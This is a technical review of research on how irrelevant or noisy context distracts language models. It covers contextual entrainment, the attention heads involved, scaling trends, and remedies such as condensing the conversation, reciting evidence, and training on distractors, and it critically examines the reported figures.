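*Llama See, Llama Do* looks inside the network for the source of distraction and describes contextual entrainment, a tendency to assign a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the context. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly completes "Greece is located on the continent of", but putting the single word "Asia" in front distracts it. The effect also occurs with random words. If "Promotion" comes before a question about the colour of mangoes, that word becomes a more likely answer.

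The probability of the copied word typically rises by a factor of 10 to 100, but it usually starts between 0.00001 and 0.001. Even a hundredfold increase from 0.001 gives only 0.1, so copying would seldom make a model name "promotion" as a colour. The increase matters more when the context contains a plausible answer. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia".

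The team traced entrainment to particular attention heads, which are the separate attention calculations that each transformer layer runs in parallel, each with its own weights. They trained a mask that switches heads on and off, and used it to identify between 3 and 10% of the heads as responsible. Setting their output to zero greatly reduced the effect and made the model's answers similar to those it gave with no added context. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and errors, because the team changed the heads and observed the result.

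*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how entrainment changes with model size in seven models from one family, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and confirmed the trends in a second family. When the context contained a false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the boost to the wrong answer's internal score fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest. The boost to a random word in the context rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

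A rise of *x* in a token's score multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by e<sup>*x*</sup>. The random word's odds were therefore multiplied by about 2.3 in the smallest model and 7.2 in the largest. The boost roughly followed the power law *aN*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters. The exponent *b* was −0.33 for false statements, 0.22 for random words, and 0.09 for statements about other subjects, such as "The water is warm".

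Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models copy patterns more readily but are also better at rejecting claims that conflict with what they learned in training. A random word contains no claim to reject. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured only the models' outputs and did not identify separate parts of the network for the two abilities. The models are also old and small, so extending the curves to current models is risky.

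A model that copies more from its context doesn't necessarily give more wrong answers, because an irrelevant word can get a bigger boost and still be far less likely than the answer. In NoisyBench, noise generally hurt larger Qwen3 models less.

### Weaker support for the right answer

Putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's internal score for "Berlin", which copying does not explain. Copying could raise the score for "computers" and so reduce the probability of "Berlin", because the two words compete, but it would not lower the score for "Berlin" itself.

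In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues found that the network's representation of Germany kept its usual associations after the irrelevant sentence. The attention heads that normally find an answer in the context gave unrelated text about 1% of their attention, compared with 19 to 27% for a correct answer stated in the context. Yet the correct answer's score often fell. As in the reasoning traces where models dismissed Shakespeare, selecting the relevant text did not prevent interference.

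To find the source, the team gave every head *h* an intrusion score, which is the average over many prompts of

*a*<sub>h</sub> × max(0, *c*<sub>clean</sub> − *c*<sub>noisy</sub>)

Here *a*<sub>h</sub> is the head's attention to the irrelevant text, and *c* is the head's direct contribution to the score of the correct answer. A head scores highly if it attends to the irrelevant text and supports the correct answer less than it would without that text.

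They then separated each head's output into a part from the irrelevant text and a part from everything else. In the older model GPT-2 XL, adding the irrelevant text lowered the selected heads' combined support for the correct answer by 2.95, but only 0.04 of this drop came directly from that text. Nearly all the rest came from weaker contributions by the question. These heads had moved about a quarter of their attention to the irrelevant text, which left less for the question.

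The team tested this by stopping about ten attention heads, or 1% of the total, from attending to the context when the model predicted the next token. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors across four sets of questions. On GSM-IC problems, for example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 64% without noise, 47% with noise, and 59% with noise but the heads blocked. The team had selected the heads using simple factual questions, so their effect on arithmetic suggests that their role is fairly general.

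The average may be slightly too high because it includes a 63% recovery on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. That recovery is 45% when the comparison includes only settings where the team tried every intervention, which would lower the average to 52%. The choice of heads also matters, since blocking twenty heads, including some that also find useful evidence, recovered only about 31%.

Another intervention recovered 97.6%, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. At each step, it replaced the network's state at the last position with the state from a clean run. It did this with only two layers remaining, where the clean state already contains most of what the model needs to give its clean answer, so near-complete recovery is unsurprising.

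The explanation also fits some models better than others. On simple factual questions, blocking the selected heads raised the probability of the correct answer in Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL. It had no clear effect in Qwen2.5-7B and slightly lowered the probability in Llama after a long irrelevant passage. In Qwen, short irrelevant sentences raised the correct answer's score on average. All the main models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and no chat training, and the tests did not include conversations with several messages.

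The heads involved appear to differ from those behind copying. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the twenty heads with the highest intrusion scores belonged to a set of 36 entrainment heads from the earlier work. If one set of heads caused both effects, the two groups should overlap substantially. But a complete lack of overlap could easily occur by chance, because twenty heads chosen at random would miss all 36 about half the time. The entrainment set also comes from questions about capital cities, and other questions might involve different heads.

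### Which kinds of noise can these accounts explain?

Copying explains errors best when the distractor contains a possible answer, such as the 90-cent wage that a user proposed and then withdrew. It explains less of the harm from fillers, because "um" is rarely a plausible answer. Repeating a message boosts only words already in the conversation, including the correct details.

*The Illusion of Robustness* concludes that a bias towards copying can't fully explain the instability. Made-up words, which are strings of random letters, changed many results even though they share very little with the question or the answer.

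Weaker support from the question is a more likely explanation for the effects of made-up words, random documents and old chats, since any text can take up attention. It might also explain why noise sometimes corrects an answer. If the question initially favours a wrong answer, reducing that support could let the right one score higher. Kukreja and colleagues did not test this idea, and their example gives only limited support for extending the explanation to meaningless text. The single word "Calculator." lowered the score of "Berlin" by 0.2, compared with 1.1 for the sentence about computers.

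Neither account explains the losses that Du and colleagues found with masked padding, because the model could not attend to the padding at all.

Reduced checking can explain errors after long unrelated text or earlier exchanges when a model writes out its reasoning, but not when it has to answer at once. It also doesn't fit the NoisyBench results for similar distractors, where models wrote longer reasoning.

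None of these experiments directly explains why models lost 2.5 to 3 points after repeated messages and fillers in Singh and colleagues' conversations. The closest result is that a single earlier exchange can shorten later reasoning, since each "um" also adds an exchange. But those earlier exchanges contained complete problems, and most of the models Singh and colleagues tested do not write long reasoning traces. Testing whether an "um" also shortens reasoning would require giving reasoning models the filler conversations and recording both trace length and accuracy.

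## Which remedies do these tests support?

The strongest evidence is for training a model on problems with many distractors, although the tests mostly use the same kinds of noise as the training. Shortening the context also helps, but some of the benefit also appears on clean prompts, and the shorter version can omit text the task needs. Instructions to ignore irrelevant text have had mixed results.

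Many remedies improve performance even without noise. If a remedy adds four points to both clean and noisy scores, the model has become better at the task, but noise still costs it as much as before. The better measure is therefore the extra gain:

extra gain = (gain on noisy prompts) − (gain on clean prompts)

### Condensing the conversation

Condensation replaces earlier turns with a shorter version that should keep what the task needs. In MT-OSC, a method from Singh and colleagues, a second language model does this in the background. After four exchanges, it receives the history and three worked examples, and rewrites the four exchanges as one. The user's fifth message still goes out with the full history, so the user doesn't have to wait for the condensation. From the sixth message on, the chat model receives the condensed exchange followed by any later ones in full. After three more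 exchanges, the second model condenses again.

A simple rule called the Decider sometimes blocks this step. It looks for words that recur across the model's replies, ignoring words the user has already used. If the average overlap is above 20% and the user's messages total more than 1,000 tokens, the program keeps the full history, because condensing such a dense conversation could lose important information.

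In the conversation about Elvis's drive, condensation makes a guess look like a fact. The condensed user message keeps the question, the starting point, the five hours west and the turn, but the condensed reply puts Elvis 300 miles from home without saying that the model assumed his speed. A plain summary without the worked examples is worse because it puts the 300 miles in the user's message.

The table shows how many percentage points condensation added to the six models' average accuracy under each kind of noise, calculated from the published scores.

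| Task | Repetition | Filler | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | +0.8 | +3.1 | +1.9 |
| Function calls | +7.2 | +5.9 | +7.5 |
| Python functions | +5.1 | +4.8 | +13.0 |
| Database queries | +2.5 | +3.5 | +4.6 |
| Mean | +3.9 | +4.3 | +6.7 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that their condensation method successfully handles noise. But they describe its gains of about 4 points on repetition and filler as similar to its gain on clean conversations, so the extra gain for these two kinds of noise is close to zero. The extra gain for diversions is a little under 3 points. Diversions lower scores by about 7.9 points with the full history and still lower them by about 5 with condensation.

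Most of that extra gain comes from Python, which has only 45 conversations in the clean test set. Without Python, the mean gain for diversion is 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for repetition and 4.2 for filler.

The six-message threshold complicates the comparison with clean conversations, though this is an inference from the procedure, not a finding of the paper. Only six of the 107 clean database conversations were long enough for condensation. The rest had four or five user messages, so adding one or two noisy turns would make many of them long enough. Average accuracy could then rise because the method applied to more conversations, even if the condensed history still contained the noise.

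That can't easily explain why diversion gained more than repetition and filler, since all three add one or two turns. So condensation probably removes some of the harm from diversions. It can't remove all of it, because in a six-message conversation it changes only the history for the last reply, and it keeps the fifth exchange in full, including any noise.

The team attributes the gains on clean conversations to condensation reducing the influence of the model's early wrong assumptions. The same could happen in noisy conversations, where each extra turn gives the model another chance to guess. Checking how many condensed histories still contain the diversion would help separate this effect from the effect of removing the diversion.

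### When the shorter version loses something

Condensing a conversation means guessing what later questions will need. In one of the clean tests, the user supplies a document and then asks ten questions about it. With condensation, the average reply rating fell from 8.67 to 8.01 out of ten, and it fell for all 13 models tested. The Decider didn't prevent this. A likely reason is that the condensed history left out details that later questions asked about.

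Losses were larger without the Decider. On a task where the model describes a table, the score for similarity to a reference description fell from 0.18 to 0.09. In one conversation, the user had highlighted cells about an event called AFC 3. The model included AFC 3 in its description when given the full history, but mentioned only a list of events when given the condensed one.

Deleting old exchanges can be worse than keeping them. When only the latest four were kept, GPT-4.1's accuracy on function calls fell from 61.5% to 51.9%. Condensing the history instead raised accuracy to 69.2%.

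Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with three methods that use a language model to refine the prompt or keep notes for later. These methods brought little improvement on NoisyBench and sometimes discarded information the task needed. The model doing the editing has to read the noise, so it can be misled too.

### Reciting the evidence before solving the problem

Reciting the evidence avoids some of this guesswork because the model has the question when it selects what to keep. Du and colleagues first ask the model to copy out the relevant information from a long prompt. The model then solves the problem from a new, short prompt that contains only that information and the question.

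For Mistral-7B on GSM8K arithmetic, 26,250 tokens of essays lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 35.5%. With recitation, the same essays lowered it from 76.2% to 66.7%. Recitation therefore raised accuracy by 31.2 points with the essays and 5.6 points without them, a difference of 25.6 points. But this was an easy case, because the evidence was a single block at the start of the prompt, included worked steps towards the solution, and looked nothing like the essays.

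The results for GPT-4o are much less impressive. The team tested the model on two sets of document questions from RULER, a benchmark for long prompts. The largest gain was 4 points, on the second set at 32,000 tokens, where recitation raised accuracy from 68.4% to 72.4%. On the same set, the gain was 2 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.2 at 128,000, so accuracy fell between those lengths by almost as much with recitation (7.8 points) as without it (8.0). On the first set, recitation added 1.8 points at 4,000 tokens and nothing at 128,000.

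Recitation also depends on the model finding the right text. The team did not report RULER results for open models because the models' retrieval errors pushed their scores below those of the ordinary method. A hard negative distractor could cause the same failure, since a model that mistakes the distractor for evidence will copy it into the short prompt and may leave out the relevant passage.

Even so, removing irrelevant text has an advantage over leaving it in and asking the model to be more careful. When Rodionov and colleagues told models to recheck their finished reasoning, accuracy improved more if the Shakespeare text had been removed.

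### Telling the model to ignore noise

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. For GSM-IC, Shi and colleagues told the models to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" in the questions. They also tried a worked example with an irrelevant detail. In it, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and Liz has 4 peaches. The solution counts the apples without mentioning the peaches.

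Both changes consistently improved accuracy on the noisy problems. With one standard prompting method, OpenAI's Codex already solved 95% of the problems without noise, so much of any large gain with that method must have come from handling the added sentence better. However, the tests used models from 2022 and added only a single sentence of noise.

Taking the most common answer from several attempts also helped, but this remedy isn't specific to noisy context. With a prompt that simply asked for step-by-step reasoning, it also raised Codex's accuracy on the clean problems from 44% to 76%.

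Later results are less encouraging. Shaw and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore morally irrelevant circumstances helped Qwen3-4B but not Llama or Gemma. Lee and colleagues tested a related but different approach, a prompt format designed to help models find and use information in a large collection of documents. The format changed two Qwen models' average scores across the three kinds of noise by less than half a point. A third model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gained 6.4 points with hard negatives but lost 3.2 with random chats.

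Asking a model for more reasoning did not stop irrelevant text from shortening its reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues prompted gpt-oss-120b to make maximum effort on olympiad problems. Its reasoning was about 14% longer than with the standard prompt, whether or not the context included Shakespeare's plays, so the plays still shortened it by 51%.

The extra gain in accuracy was about 2.8 points for both Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, while gpt-oss-120b lost 2.3 points by the same measure. With 400 problems, differences of this size could be due to chance.

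### Training on distractors

The largest extra gain comes from GSM-DC, the arithmetic problems built from graphs. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 problems, varying only the number of distractors. The training problems had at most 15 steps, and the test also included problems with 16 to 22 steps. The table shows the percentage of solutions in which every step was correct.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, clean | Up to 15 steps, noisy | 16–22 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, noisy |
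|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium number | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

On problems of up to 15 steps, distractors lowered the score of the model trained on clean problems by 46 points, but lowered the score of the model trained with many distractors by only 4.4. The two models did equally well on clean problems, so the second model's advantage on problems with distractors was about 42 points.

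Training with fewer distractors made the model much less sensitive to noise but lowered its accuracy on clean problems by 13 to 15 points. On the longest problems, versions trained this way did worse than the one trained without any distractors. It is unclear why. The tests used only one small model, so larger models may behave differently.

The team improved the results further with a second model that scores partial solutions. At each step, the program generates several ways to continue and keeps the best-rated ones. This raised the accuracy of the model trained with many distractors from 18.6% to 24.2% on the long noisy problems, but only from 78.0% to 79.5% on the shorter ones.

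Yang and colleagues describe the longer problems as a test outside the training distribution, but the distractors come from the same templates as in training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model would also ignore other kinds of distractor, such as the five small kiwis or a remark about meeting rooms.

### Rewarding the model for finding the right text

Lee and colleagues trained on more varied noise and rewarded part of the reasoning as well as the answer. Their training set contains questions with distractors, hints or both. A hint is useful information that doesn't give away the answer.

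The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to each question and the training favours those with the highest rewards. The model gets one reward for a correct answer. With the "rationale-aware reward", it can get a second for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning, which a judge model compares with the hint or other reference text. Without the second reward, a model that ignores the useful text but happens to remember the answer scores as well as one that uses the text.

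The table shows the published scores averaged over the eleven tasks and three kinds of noise. "Imitation" means ordinary training on example replies.

| Model | No training | Imitation | Reward for answer | Reward for answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.3 | 27.7 | 44.5 | 47.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33.4 | 34.0 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.2 | 36.9 | 53.1 | 54.3 |

Adding the second reward raised scores by 1 to 3 points over rewarding answers alone. The total gain was much smaller for the 30-billion-parameter model than for the other two. Imitation lowered both Qwen models' scores by about 14 to 15 points, which the team attributes to the models forgetting skills they already had.

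The published averages make some gains look far larger. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score with hard negatives rose by 306% on the paper's harmonic mean, which a few very low scores dominate. The arithmetic mean rose by 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4. The paper also reports a 55% improvement for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that table row rises by only 25%.

The starting scores are also uncertain. With random documents, Qwen3-4B scored 18.7 on competition mathematics at the start of this comparison, but 60.0 on the same task in the main results. Some of the gain could therefore depend on an unusually weak baseline.

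Lee and colleagues say that their method also improves performance on clean prompts, but they compare training methods only on noisy ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much more the method helps on noisy prompts than on clean ones. They do report that distractors affected the model's reasoning less often as training went on, which suggests that the improvement wasn't only general.

The training and test texts came from different sources, so the gains carry over to new documents and chats. But both sets contain the same three kinds of noise, and the team wrote the hard negatives for both with the same procedure. They did not test the model on a kind of noise left out of its training.

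### New formats and longer contexts

Training can also teach a model to leave stray comments in a document alone. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples made the same way as DistractionIF, their benchmark of leftover comments in documents. The reward was the share of the five criteria that a reply met. The pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the instruction and document came in one message, the only format used in training. It rose from 60.0% to 75.5% when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

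The pass rate rose only from 63.4% to 66.3% in the format closest to a conversation, where the document comes in one message and the instruction in the next. Scores on two general tests of instruction-following rose by less than a point, so most of the improvement seems specific to handling leftover text. The training carried over to new formats, but the experiment doesn't test new kinds of leftover text.

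Rodionov and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on a mixture of ordinary problems and problems preceded by up to 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare or unrelated exchanges. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges shortened the model's reasoning on MATH-500 by 40%. Afterward, the same amount shortened it by only 9%.

Accuracy hardly benefited. With those 32,000 tokens it rose from 89.1% to 89.8%, while accuracy without noise rose from 94.5% to 96.1%, so the gain with noise was 0.9 points smaller. The gain with noise was 0.7 points larger than the gain without it for 16,000 tokens of exchanges, and 0.8 points larger for 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Restoring the length of the reasoning did not restore its quality, which suggests that shorter reasoning was not the main reason this model made more mistakes.

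Training a model to ignore text could also make it overlook something useful. GSM-DC offers some reassurance, because the model trained with many distractors still used every necessary quantity in most problems of up to 15 steps. DistractionIF is less reassuring, because every example rewards the model for ignoring editorial comments, and people sometimes paste a draft with such comments and ask a model to carry them out.
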